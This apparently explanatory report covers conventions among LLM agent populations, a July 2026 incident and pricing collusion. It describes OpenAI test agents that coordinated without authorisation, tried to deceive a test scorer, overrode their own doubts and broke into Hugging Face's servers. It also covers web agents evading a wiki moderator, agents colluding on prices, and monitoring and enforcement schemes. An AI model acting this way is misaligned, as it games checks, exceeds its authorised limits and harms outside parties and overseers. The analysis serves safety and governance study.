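Once a population has settled on a letter, an agent that tries another one loses points, so conventions usually last. Flint Ashery and colleagues tested what happens when some agents, which they call a committed minority, play the other letter every time, even when they lose points. All the other agents switch if this minority is large enough, and the population stays mixed if it is too small.

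| Model | Committed agents needed to replace M with Q | Committed agents needed to replace Q with M |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 6 of 48 (13%) | 1 of 48 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 10 of 24 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5 of 24 (21%) | 5 of 24 (21%) |
| Llama 2 70B | 16 of 24 (67%) | 11 of 24 (46%) |

Most models gave up Q more easily than M, the letter they favoured as a group. Llama 3.1 agents abandoned Q without any outside pressure. The Llama 3 figures are not strictly comparable with the rest because they come from only three runs and the agents remembered three meetings instead of five. Earlier experiments with people put the threshold at about 25%, but the models' thresholds vary too widely for any single figure to serve as a safe limit.

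In the game, losing points has no consequences for a committed agent. A company trying to change a real convention would lose money on failed deals until the others switched. It might accept those losses if the new convention were valuable enough, and a low threshold would keep them small.

### Did the models already know the game?

In *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, Barrie and Törnberg (2025) doubt that the agents discovered anything. The naming game is well known, so a model may recognise it from its training data and reproduce the usual outcome. They also argue that the rules make agreement trivial, because agents in the classic game discard all other names after a match.

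*Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), by the researchers who ran the experiment, accepts that leaked training data could spoil some experiments with groups of models, but maintains that this doesn't rule out genuine group effects, which differ from model to model.

The critics are right that agreement itself is unsurprising, since the prompt rewards agents for matching. Rewards may not be essential, though. *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?* (2026) reports that 24 GPT-4o agents also moved towards a shared name without rewards.

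Leakage explains the choice of name less well. If the models recognised the game, that would explain why they agreed, but not why they agreed on M. Flint Ashery and colleagues also replaced the letters with random six-character strings and reworded the prompt, and populations still favoured one string over the other. The evidence for a hidden group preference is therefore stronger than the evidence that agents invented the practice of agreeing.

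### The majority force

Agents in the naming game learn about the group one partner at a time. In *AI agents can coordinate via majority-following beyond human scale* (Science Advances, 2026), De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia instead let each agent see all the others' choices at once.

In the 2024 preprint *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, half the agents start with one meaningless option, such as "k", and half with another, such as "z". A program picks an agent at random, shows it a list of all the other agents with their current choices, and asks which option it wants to support. The agent has no memory of earlier turns and gains nothing by agreeing. The program repeats this with another agent until everyone agrees or time runs out.

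Let m be the share of agents supporting k minus the share supporting z. It is 0 when the group is evenly split and 1 when everyone supports k. The probability that the next agent chooses k is

P(m) = ½[1 + tanh(βm)],

where tanh is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1. The number β is the majority force, which measures how strongly an agent follows the larger side. If β is 0, the agent in effect tosses a coin. If β is very large, it almost always joins the majority. In the preprint, this curve fitted nine of the ten models well. The exception, GPT-3.5 Turbo, tended to go against small majorities.

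Suppose 60 of 100 agents support k and 40 support z, so m is 0.2. With a weak force of 0.5, the next agent chooses k with probability ½[1 + tanh(0.1)], or about 55%. With a strong force of 3, the probability is ½[1 + tanh(0.6)], or about 77%.

The agent whose turn it is had a 60% chance of already supporting k. With the weak force, its turn therefore lowers the expected number of k supporters by 0.05, and the group drifts back towards an even split. With the strong force, its turn raises the expected number by 0.17, and the majority grows. The change between these two outcomes happens at a force of 1.

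A force slightly above 1 produces a lasting majority but not full agreement. At 1.5, for example, a group of 100 would hover around a 93 to 7 split. To agree completely in a reasonable time, a group of N agents needs a force of more than about half the natural logarithm of N, which is 2.3 for 100 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. For most models, the force also weakens as the list of other agents gets longer, so a group can become too large to agree.

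| Model | Estimated largest group that can agree |
|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | About 30 |
| GPT-4o | About 80 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | About 1,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | More than 1,000, the largest size tested |

These models date from the first half of 2024, so their limits are weak evidence about the agents companies use now. The more capable models could agree in larger groups, which suggests that current limits are higher, but this trend is based on a few old models. The time GPT-4 Turbo needed with 1,000 agents comes from a single run.

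Press coverage compared these limits with the 150 to 300 people who can supposedly maintain a stable social group. The comparison is loose, because people in such groups know one another and share goals, while the agents only read a list. De Marzo told ScienceAlert that the results show "a basic ingredient is in place", not that agents can work together on complex tasks.

### What the experiments leave out

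Neither experiment has a correct answer or practical stakes. De Marzo told Eric Dolan (*Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion*, 2026) that he would expect goals or rewards to make coordination easier. That is plausible if everyone gains equally from agreement, as in the naming game.

Agents with different principals often want different conventions. A buyer's agent and a supplier's agent both benefit from a standard deadline for paying invoices, but the buyer wants 60 days and the supplier wants ten. The deadline that becomes standard may depend on which side has more agents or can hold out longer, though neither experiment tests this.

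Later studies have added some of the missing features. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, replaced the meaningless labels with 100 pairs of opinions and tested nine models, including GPT-5 mini. Models lean towards one side of many of these pairs, so the formula becomes P(m) = ½[1 + tanh(β(m + h))], where h is the strength of the lean. When the majority is on the other side, the lean opposes the majority force.

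In groups of 50 agents, a large enough starting majority could keep the group on the side that the model normally disfavours, but only on some subjects. Agents running on Gemma 3 27B always returned to favouring renewable energy over fossil fuels, however few supported it at the start. The researchers estimate from the measured values of β and h that a group could get stuck on its disfavoured side for about 30% of the pairs with GPT-5 mini and about 60% with a small Gemini model.

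They call this collective misalignment, meaning that a group holds the opposite of its usual position. The term sounds more alarming than what they measured, since one of the pairs of positions is cats and dogs, but the mechanism would work the same way for a position that matters.

Studies of a single agent facing an invented majority have had mixed results. They adapt a 1950s experiment in which the psychologist Solomon Asch had people judge the length of lines after others had given an obviously wrong answer. According to Dolan, a study by De Marzo's group found that models judged lines perfectly when alone but began to give wrong answers when the prompt showed a group doing so. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026), by contrast, two Llama models and gpt-oss-120B almost never followed a wrong majority. When the prompt named the Asch experiment, gpt-oss-120B began to conform,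 as one would expect from Barrie and Törnberg's objection if the model had learned the experiment's expected result.

Current models still follow a majority when several answers are acceptable. In *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026) asked six models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, to fill in a blank in a sentence. They then gave each model a choice between its favourite word and another word, and told it that up to ten other participants had all chosen the other word.

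If the model sometimes wrote the other word itself, ten participants raised that word's share of the answers by an average of 49 percentage points. The increase was 30 points if the model had never written the word but it meant nearly the same. If the meaning was very different, there was no increase. Ten participants had little more effect than five.

This pattern matters for conventions because they usually settle a choice between options that are about equally good. A current model may resist a majority that is plainly wrong and still adopt whichever message format or payment deadline looks popular. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou suggest, but did not test, that a series of small steps could lead a model further than one large step.

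There is less evidence on populations that mix models. In *KoAGE* (2026), groups built from four models coined Korean names for unfamiliar cards. The groups produced 31 shared names in 32 sessions, although a name counted as shared even if only two agents reported it. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3 Flash proposed 25 of the 31. Speaking first seldom explained this, since the agent that proposed the winning name had opened the conversation in only eight sessions. If this happens elsewhere, a few widely used models could supply the conventions for everyone's agents without the models' developers intending it.

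None of these studies follows agents with different principals through months of real work. Anthropic's hiring test did have a right answer, but it ended with a single vote, so it cannot show whether a mistaken agreement would last.

### Testing for conventions and steering them

Baronchelli (2026), one of the researchers behind the naming game, argues in *Who governs the swarm?* that someone could inspect every agent and still miss the preference that ends up governing the group. This is true of the usual inspection, which asks a fresh agent a question and records its answer. In the two-word game, a developer could find the preference by testing one agent on all 1,365 histories and using the results to simulate the group. But a working agent's history may include thousands of emails and documents, which allow too many possible histories to test, so the developer has to run a whole population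 and see what it settles on.

That population needs to be about as large as the real one. In a trial with ten GPT-4o agents, the choice between "White" and "African" would have looked fairly open, but 1,000 agents would almost always choose the same word. The trial should also include the other models the agents will meet, since populations of different models can settle on opposite conventions.

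A small committed group is hard to spot because each of its agents sends valid messages and may just look stubborn. An operator that knows how many agents each principal controls has a better chance of noticing such a group. It could then limit any one principal's share of the population, but the naming game doesn't show what limit would be safe.

The operator also controls what agents see of one another. In the majority-force experiments, agents respond to the list they are shown, whether or not it is accurate. A minority that posts more than everyone else can therefore look like a majority, as De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues point out. A platform could reduce this effect by counting each principal once, or by not showing agents which option is popular.

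Removing the committed agents may not undo the damage. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues found that some groups returned to their old position after the committed agents left, but others kept the new one because by then each agent was following the rest. An operator may have to clear the agents' memories, correct the list they see, or introduce committed agents of its own. Any of these would give the operator power over a convention that no principal agreed to, so the people the convention affects need a way to contest it.

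Operators could also use committed agents to establish a useful convention, such as a common format for cancelling appointments. This works only when each agent does best by doing what the others do, which isn't true of the rate of requests at the clinic.

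## What happened when a population of agents organised itself without permission?

Researchers deliberately assembled the populations in the naming game, but in July 2026 a population formed inside OpenAI even though the company had meant every agent to work alone. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files and divided work among themselves, and about 700 of them joined the break-in at Hugging Face.

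The most detailed account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The three investigators work for METR and Redwood Research, which study the risks of AI systems. They spent six days at OpenAI with the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the reasoning the agents wrote as they worked. OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered, agreed on its seven questions with the investigators, and could remove confidential details from the report.

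Most transcripts were extremely long, so the investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol to do much of the reading. Copies of that model had taken part in the incident, and it often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was analysing. The counts of agents and messages are therefore more reliable than its judgements about why the agents acted as they did.

### How the group formed

OpenAI was running a test called ExploitGym, in which each agent must use a known flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden string of text, the flag. This is impossible for an estimated 30% to 40% of the programs, because the flaw does not lead to the flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents together, some with enough budget to run for days. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

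While looking for another way to pass, agents with impossible tasks noticed traces of one another in an internal service that supplied software to all of them. On the evening of July 8, an agent that called itself PHASEONE10841 concluded that it could not solve its task and left a request for help on the service. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

PHASEONE10841 did not know that other agents had started a smaller message board about five hours earlier. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the behaviour back to a training run in May, when an agent left a note asking others for a missing file. In early July, OpenAI had wiped one such board as a side effect of rebuilding the service after an outage. The agents' habit of leaving each other messages therefore didn't depend on one inventive agent.

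Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task and could have submitted it. But they had read the published paper on ExploitGym and inferred that an automated scorer would check their transcripts and fail any agent that had not used the intended flaw. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the few days the agents then spent trying to fool one could not have improved their scores.

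### Dividing the work

About ten hours after the first message, a second agent with the same impossible task and a much larger budget introduced itself. PHASEONE10841 sent it a file of notes, and the newcomer took over. It gave other agents hundreds of assignments, about 10% of all those on the board while it was active. Those agents often passed parts of the work on, forming a delegation chain that no human principal had authorised. Wijk and colleagues sampled 30 agents at random and found that 9 had received work traceable to the newcomer.

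The newcomer had no power to punish an agent that ignored it, so the work depended on conventions. Agents used "HOLD" to ask others to wait and "VETO" to block a proposal, and only the "owner" of a shared file was meant to change it. Once, a file disappeared while its owner was silent. A teammate looked up what the group had done in a similar case, announced a countdown, and replaced the file when nobody objected. When the owner returned, it thanked the teammate.

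Other agents ignored holds and overwrote one another's work. One gave the group about 40 seconds to veto a risky proposal, then went ahead because nobody had replied.

The history of the agents' mailboxes shows that a convention can fail at first and spread later. An agent created the first mailbox on July 9, but no other agent ever used it. About five hours later, a second agent found the main list too crowded and set up its own mailbox, apparently without knowing about the first. Another mailbox appeared eight hours after that, and another agent copied the idea within minutes. By July 13, the agents had posted nearly 20,000 messages that used mailboxes.

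The agents also had trouble identifying one another, because any of them could post under any name. On July 13, one admitted that it had accidentally impersonated another and set off an unwanted action. Some agents then began to sign messages cryptographically, which let others check whether two messages came from the same agent. At least 19 agents published keys, and together they sent 429 signed messages. At least one recipient trusted a signature without checking it.

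### What the agents gained from one another

The agents benefited mainly from information that none could get alone. An agent stopped running once it submitted its answer, so it never learned what the scorer did next. In a group, one agent could end its run in a way that left evidence for the others. OpenAI adds that the board let agents keep notes after a run ended and pool computing power allotted to separate tasks.

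These experiments often put an agent's task at risk. The newcomer appointed recruiters, which looked for agents with little budget left and pressed them to volunteer. Many volunteers had already seen the correct flag and believed that the scorer would fail them for it, so they thought they had little to lose. One agent promised to take part, then tried to delay by two hours. Another agent told it that its score was already worthless and that the result could save hundreds. The first agent decided to keep its promise, but the investigators could not confirm that it went through with the experiment.

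The effort produced useful tools and some facts about the scorer, but by July 13 the agents had found no general way to deceive it. Wijk and colleagues could not tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction. Some of it clearly wasted effort. Some agents repeatedly predicted, from very little data, when their machines would next restart, and others changed their plans to fit predictions that turned out to be wrong.

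### Why agents joined the break-in

The attack on Hugging Face grew out of the search for information about the scorer. Some agents hoped that private data on the platform would include records of earlier test runs. Early on July 11, one of them gained access to data on Hugging Face's servers. After a second agent confirmed the method and posted it, hundreds of agents dropped other work to join. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% took part, some only briefly.

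Wijk and colleagues looked at 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and had other AI agents tag the reasons each one gave in its written reasoning. An agent could have several reasons.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or gaining access to it | 97 |
| Finding a solution or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Obtaining shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
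| Exploring an opportunity | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent or the division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents or the group | 21 |

The investigators had no time to check these tags closely. If the tags are roughly right, most agents joined because they thought the attack would help with the test, not simply because another agent told them to. They thought this largely because of a false belief that the messages kept reinforcing.

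Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." These doubts rarely changed what the agents did. OpenAI describes one agent that paused because it did not want to harm a real system. It continued after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and treated the message as authorisation.

A few agents refused, including one that recognised the attack as malicious and stayed out. The group also rejected a proposal to email the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, because it judged that this would manipulate a real person. These agents were breaking into a company's servers at the time, so their remaining scruples offered little protection.

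The attack lost momentum early on July 12, when a large share of the agents stopped running at about the same time. The investigators do not know why. All eleven agents they had identified as the main coordinators were gone by then, and Hugging Face shut out the rest on July 13.

### The German wiki

*The Crowd in the Machine* (Simon, 2026) describes a separate case, based on a reconstruction by a group called the Nightingale Collective, in which the agents had no hacking task. In May 2026, OpenAI agents doing timed research on the web began posting on DseWiki, a German-language site about programming, although they were supposed only to read web pages. The site was about 25 years old and had received about 20 edits in the previous ten years. The agents made about 17,000 edits under more than 3,700 names to share answers and ways around their restrictions.

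When the site's moderator began deleting the pages in alphabetical order, agents made backup copies with names beginning with "ZZZ" so that they would be deleted last. As in the mailbox case, agents had invented a convention to solve a shared problem, but this one worked against a moderator who was trying to protect their own site.

The case weakens the idea that only agents with instructions to hack will behave this way, but it is less well documented. One agent could use several names, so the number of names does not show how many agents there were. The Nightingale Collective also could not establish whether OpenAI was training the agents or testing them. The case does not independently confirm the July incident, because both groups of agents came from the same developer.

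### Did the group make its members worse?

Anderson, writing before METR's findings came out, argued that the group worsened its members' behaviour, because some agents justified the attack by noting that their peers were taking part. He also suggested that the group may instead have attracted agents that were already misbehaving, because an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was looking for a way to cheat.

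METR's findings support the alternative as an explanation of who joined the board. Agents usually found it while trying to get around an impossible task. According to OpenAI, none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board were among those 198. The 1,200 agents on the board were a small and unusual minority of the tens of thousands running.

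On July 11, the share of agents on the board taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to more than 90% within hours. Attraction does not explain this rise, because many of these agents had already been there for some time. The change came from something they learned or heard after they arrived. Breaking into another company is also a more serious offence than cheating on a test, and few of the agents could have done it without the method that one agent posted.

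The group may have influenced them by persuading reluctant agents, or by giving a means of attack to agents that were already willing to use it. The agent that resumed after the "GO" message is an example of persuasion, but the reasons in the table mostly fit the second explanation.

To separate the two, the investigators would have needed an experiment in which agents running on the same model faced the same impossible tasks, with one group seeing only the method and the other also seeing that its peers were using it. They could not run one because OpenAI had deactivated the main model and barred its own researchers from using it, and the transcripts came only from agents that had used the board.

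### The missing safeguards

The agents had fewer safeguards than the models OpenAI's customers use. OpenAI had made them less likely to refuse hacking requests so that it could measure what they could do. It also had monitors that checked agents' written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but these were not running during the July tests. OpenAI estimates that the monitors it was using by August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

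OpenAI also found that its standard instructions and software for ChatGPT can make a model over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during the test. This is the company's own figure, and it describes the behaviour of a model rather than a group. If 1,000 of 10,000 agents would try to break in without safeguards, a hundredfold reduction would still leave 10. At Hugging Face, one agent's discovery was enough to give hundreds a way in. The safeguards would have to make agents less willing to use such a discovery as well as less likely to make it.

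The missing safeguards are therefore a good reason not to expect the same thing from a company's customer-service agents, but a weaker reason to dismiss the incident. Developers will keep testing capable models with reduced safeguards, and others can run models with few safeguards to begin with. Better detection alone would not have been enough. In late May, one of OpenAI's teams had seen agents using a message board, but the leaders who handled the outage in July did not know how significant this was.

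### Did training teach the agents to follow one another?

OpenAI trains some agents to work under an orchestrator, an agent that splits up a task and assigns the parts. The company believes this training taught the agents to communicate even where it had given them no way to do so. CyberScoop quotes OpenAI's technical report as saying the company trained the main model for persistence and multi-agent collaboration, among other capabilities. OpenAI found that the most serious forms of unauthorised communication became more common during one training run that contributed to this model.

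The explanation is plausible, since an agent that has learned to accept work from an orchestrator may not be good at telling an authorised one from a stranger on a message board. But the rise during training could have other causes. Agents that shared answers may have scored better, and training would then have rewarded sharing even in agents that had never worked under an orchestrator. OpenAI also found that complex cheating increased during the run. Only 25 of the 100 agents in METR's sample cited an assignment or the division of labour as a reason for joining the attack.

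Anderson also reports that copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 used public code repositories to coordinate across separate runs of a test by the UK AI Security Institute. He thinks Anthropic probably trains its agents in a similar way, so this case fits either explanation. He would be less worried if the cause were orchestrator training than if agents had learned a general strategy of banding together because it helps them succeed at hard tasks. Almost any training on such tasks could produce that strategy. OpenAI is now building training environments that teach its models to distrust unauthorised instructions, but has not yet published results that would show which explanation is right.

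### Were the agents like people in a disaster?

Simon, who works at Microsoft Security, starts his explanation from human behaviour rather than from the models. His background is in crisis informatics, the study of how people use communication technology in emergencies. When an earthquake or an attack cuts people off from their usual channels, they gather on whatever channel still works. They form new groups, agree on conventions such as a common hashtag, and make some sacrifices to help strangers. Simon finds the same pattern among OpenAI's agents and argues that they built a social network.

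The likeness is real, especially in how quickly the agents improvised conventions, but the evidence is uneven. Simon's sources for the German wiki describe no leaders and no agents that sacrificed their own task, so these parts of the comparison rest on the July incident alone. He also accepts that an agent's talk of altruism does not establish its motive. Many of the agents that volunteered thought they had already failed, so they are a poor match for people who risk their safety in a rescue.

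The comparison is weakest at explaining why the agents organised. Disaster victims lose a communication channel they were free to use, whereas OpenAI's agents never had one, because the test required them to work alone. Isolation did not lead most of them to seek out other agents, since only a small fraction of those running ended up on the board. Simon suggests that agents organise when a hard task puts them under pressure, but he also cites a counterexample. In more than 1,600 runs of a test called Silo-Bench, agents had to combine what they knew to solve a problem. They communicated a lot but still did badly, and groups of 50 or more never solved the hardest problems.

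The agents ran on two models from one company, faced the same kind of obstacle and used the same tools. Simon allows that these similarities could explain why several agents separately invented the same thing. The agents also often understood one another's cryptic messages immediately. Wijk and colleagues suggest this may be because the agents were copies of the same or similar models.

Simon's most useful point is that good coordination, accurate beliefs and staying within authorised limits are separate achievements. The agents coordinated fairly well while acting on a false belief and far outside their instructions. Hundreds of them repeated that the scorer would read their transcripts, but they were all relying on the same paper, so their agreement added no evidence. Signatures could confirm who had sent a message but not whether it was true. Simon warns that stronger proof of identity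 might help a false claim spread, because agents would trust its source. This argument does not depend on the comparison with disasters, and it applies to any population in which agents rely on what other agents tell them.

### From one owner to many

The incident shows that nominally separate agents can still become a population, and that they can develop roles and rules within days without being told to. It does not show how often this would happen among agents with different owners, because the agents at OpenAI had little reason to compete. One agent passing did not stop another from passing, and a general way to fool the scorer would have helped them all. Wijk and colleagues noticed no agents that tried to benefit from the group's work without contributing. At the clinic, by contrast, an assistant that told the other 999 about a cancelled appointment would probably lose it to one of them.

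Agents of rival firms might still cooperate where their interests coincide, as sellers' agents would to keep prices high. But they would often run on different models and have less in common. More would also be at stake. When one of OpenAI's agents gave up its run for the group, the company lost a test result. If a booking assistant gave up its patient's place because other agents asked it to, the patient would lose out without having agreed to it. The incident shows that this kind of disloyalty is possible, since many agents neglected their assigned tasks to work for the group.

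If the agents had many owners, stopping them and gathering evidence would also be harder. OpenAI could stop every agent, and because it held the messages and transcripts, investigators could trace almost any message to the agent that wrote it. Even so, the company noticed the activity only on July 19 and linked its agents to Hugging Face a day later, four days after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack. With many owners, each would hold only part of the record, and Simon notes that OpenAI acknowledges there is no agreed standard for disclosing such behaviour. A site attacked by several companies' agents would see only what they did on its own servers, and might never learn that they were working together.

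## Do agents obey written rules, or must the rules be enforced?

Many of the agents that broke into Hugging Face knowingly went beyond their task, and nothing enforced its limits. Computer scientists began asking in the 1990s whether software agents would follow written rules, and their answers still shape proposals for language-model agents.

### Rules for agents before language models

In *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995) looked for rules that would let programs by different programmers work side by side. Their example was mobile robots. A social law might, for instance, require every robot in a warehouse to keep to the right-hand side of an aisle. The designer chooses the law before any robot moves, and the law should still let every robot reach its own goal.

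This works if the robots obey. Tennenholtz (1998) pointed out that the theory assumed obedience, although an agent built by a different designer might have good reason to break a law. If a robot's owner is paid for each delivery, the robot earns its owner more by cutting across the aisle while the others keep right.

Other researchers stopped assuming that agents would obey the rules. In a normative multi-agent system, the norms are explicit data that agents can reason about and may violate, so the system needs a way to detect violations and respond to them. An electronic institution is a software environment that defines the roles agents can take, the messages each role may send and what each message leads to, but it does not control how the agents work internally. The clinic's booking system would be an electronic institution if it accepted a cancellation only from the assistant that held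 the slot.

Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, draw on this research and distinguish three ways to govern agents:

- Regimentation makes a forbidden act impossible. The clinic's system could refuse to read more than one request a minute from each patient's assistant.
- Enforcement leaves the act possible but attaches a sanction to it. The clinic could let assistants send as many requests as they like and exclude the worst offenders for an hour.
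- Meta-governance revises the rules when they fail. If patients with slow connections kept losing out, the clinic would need a procedure for changing the limit.

Regimentation reliably prevents a forbidden act when the system controls the act and can recognise it in advance. It cannot reliably prevent price collusion, because sellers must be free to set prices and the same high price can result from collusion or from high costs. Researchers have therefore used collusion to test whether a written rule is enough for language-model agents, or whether someone has to watch the market and punish violations.

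### How pricing agents come to collude

Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, traces the experiments to a 2020 study by Calvano and colleagues, which showed that simple learning programs could keep prices high without exchanging messages. These programs needed long training, which limited the practical danger. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer then gave a similar pricing game to GPT-4, which needed no training for it.

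In the game, two firms sell similar products that cost 1 each to make. In each of 300 periods, each firm's agent sets a price, then sees both prices and its own sales and profit. If the firms compete, both charge about 1.47, because at that price neither can earn more by changing only its own price. A monopolist that owned both firms would charge about 1.93.

The researchers prompted the agents to maximise long-run profit and did not mention collusion, yet prices settled above the competitive level. The agents often wrote in their notes about avoiding a price war. To test whether this concern affected their behaviour, the researchers reran the game from earlier points after replacing an agent's notes with text that expressed fear of a price war, and the agent charged more.

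Anthropic ran a larger pricing game in 2026, with three to eight agents that all paid the same wholesale price. When the agents had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. One wrote that "a price war just burns everyone's margin". When Anthropic removed the channel, the agents used a public board of listings to match one another's prices to the penny.

The agreement over the private channel is clear evidence of collusion. The matching prices are weaker evidence, because sellers of identical goods also charge the same price when they compete hard. Anthropic does not report how far above the competitive level these prices were. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) applies the stricter test of whether the agents enforce a high price, for example by punishing a firm that undercuts it. The GPT-4 agents partly met this test, since they tended to lower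 their prices after a rival did.

Collusion is also harder to sustain in some markets than in others. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar game with agents based on DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model. It calls agents patient if the prompt told them to maximise profit over a long period, and myopic if only immediate profit counted.

| Competing agents | Price above the competitive level |
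|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |
| One patient and one myopic agent | 10% |
| Two agents with unequal access to market data | 7% |
| A patient agent and a simple learning program | 2% to 8% |
| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |

A short-sighted agent undercuts its rival for a quick profit, and an agent that cannot see its rival's past prices does not know when to retaliate. A difference in model size barely changed the final price, because the larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed.

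The result with five sellers is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's finding that agents colluded in groups of up to eight. Anthropic used different models and in some games gave the agents a private channel, which would help a large group agree. It also pools the results from its games, so the collusion may have been weaker in the larger groups.

### A market with an enforced rulebook

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested rules in a Cournot market, in which firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. They copied the market from a 2024 experiment by Lin and colleagues, in which language-model agents divided the products between themselves.

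Two firms can each make up to 100 units a round, split between products A and B. The first firm can make A for $40 and B for $50, and the second firm's costs are reversed. If the firms together make Q units of a product, its price is 100 − Q/2 dollars.

If the firms compete, each makes about 47 units of the product that costs it less to make and 27 of the other. Both products then sell for about $63, and each firm earns about $1,444 a round. If each firm instead makes only its lower-cost product and produces 60 units, the price of both products rises to $70 and each firm earns $1,800. Each firm therefore earns about $356 more a round by dividing the market, while customers pay higher prices and get fewer goods.

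The researchers compared three regimes. In the first, the agents' only rule was to maximise long-run profit. In the second, each prompt also contained a "constitution" that prohibited collusion, dividing the market and restricting output, and warned that the agents' decisions might be monitored. Agents that broke it faced no penalty.

The third regime used a governance graph, which is a public, machine-readable list of the states a firm can be in, the permitted moves between them and the sanctions attached. A firm starts as Active and can move to Warning, then Fined, then Suspended. It can return to Active when a sanction expires or its conduct improves. A fined firm can also reduce its penalty by earning credits for good conduct.

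Each rule in the graph specifies whom it covers, what they must or must not do, the condition that triggers it and the consequence. One rule requires every firm to choose its quantities independently, and moves a firm from Active to Warning if the public data contain evidence of collusion.

Two programs apply the graph. The Oracle judges evidence. It contains no language model and checks the market's public history against fixed thresholds for four warning signs:

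- both firms change their output in the same direction at once
- their quantities stay unusually similar for several rounds
- one firm dominates a product
- a firm concentrates on one product

If the evidence crosses a threshold, the Oracle opens a case. A published procedure then selects a move in the graph. The second program, the Controller, checks that the graph allows this move and carries it out.

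A first-level fine takes 35% of the firm's profit for the round, a second-level fine 75% and a third-level fine 100%, with a minimum of $200. A suspended firm can't produce for a fixed period, such as five rounds. The Controller records every case and sanction in a log that allows additions but no changes. Each entry includes a digital fingerprint of the rulebook in force, so an auditor can check whether a sanction followed the published rules.

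Before each round, every agent receives a notice with its own status, its rival's status and advice on how to regain good standing. Agents can choose any quantity unless suspended. The design therefore relies mainly on enforcement, and uses regimentation for suspended agents and for the Controller, which cannot impose a penalty not listed in the graph.

### What the rulebook changed

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues ran the market 90 times under each regime, using GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash in same-model and mixed pairs. They graded each run from tier 0 (no sign of collusion) to tier 4 (severe collusion) by how much more specialised and concentrated production was than in a competitive market. A competitive firm puts about 64% of its output into its cheaper product. A run is graded tier 4 if a firm puts more than about 84% into one product.

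| | No rules | Written prohibition | Enforced graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean tier | 3.1 | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| Tier 1 (mild) | 11.1% | 11.1% | 47.8% |
| Tier 2 (moderate) | 17.8% | 20.0% | 27.8% |
| Tier 3 (strong) | 21.1% | 24.4% | 18.9% |
| Tier 4 (severe) | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |

The graph reduced the mean collusion tier in all six pairings of models. The written prohibition made no reliable difference over all the runs. It lowered the mean tier from 3.2 to 2.4 for pairs of Grok agents but raised it from 2.9 to 3.6 for pairs of GPT-5 Mini agents. No run under any regime reached tier 0, and about a quarter of the runs with the graph still ended in strong or severe collusion.

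Enforcement is a plausible explanation for the improvement, but the two rule-based regimes also gave agents different information. The prohibition used the same text in every round, while the notices told each agent that it was under review, how many clean rounds it had completed and that it should "diversify across commodities". A fourth regime with the notices but no fines would show how much of the effect came from this feedback. The researchers also tuned the graph's fines and credits in earlier trials and then fixed them for the final runs, but they tested only one wording of the prohibition.

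### How large must a fine be?

The graph is meant to work even if agents care only about profit. Suppose a firm gains 10 a round from collusion and has a 25% chance of being caught. A fine of 40 costs it 10 on average, so it breaks even. With a fine above 40, it does better by competing. In general, the condition is

pS ≥ Δπ,

where p is the probability that collusion leads to a sanction, S is the cost of the sanction and Δπ is the extra profit from colluding.

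The required fine rises quickly as detection becomes less likely. With a 10% chance of detection, it must be above 100. If the enforcer also mistakenly fines honest firms 5% of the time, colluding raises the risk of a fine by only 20 percentage points, so the fine must be above 50.

In the Cournot market, a firm that divides the market perfectly gains $356 on a profit of $1,800. A single fine of 35% of that profit would cost it $630, which deters collusion only if the chance of being fined is above about 56%. If the fine were 100% of profit, a chance above about 20% would be enough.

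The agents didn't behave as if they had done this calculation in advance. The Controller took action in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions, and the first sanction took effect around the fifth round on average. It seems likely that many agents changed course after a warning or a penalty, which is reasonable since they were never told the odds of detection. If the threat alone had been enough, there would have been few fines. For some agents, the change didn't last. One GPT-5 Mini firm had paid $3,028 in fines by round 25, and its count of clean rounds was zero.

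Correction after the fact is good enough when a market repeats every few seconds and each round does little damage. It would be a poor way to govern an act such as the break-in at Hugging Face, where a single success does most of the harm.

### Why some fines fail

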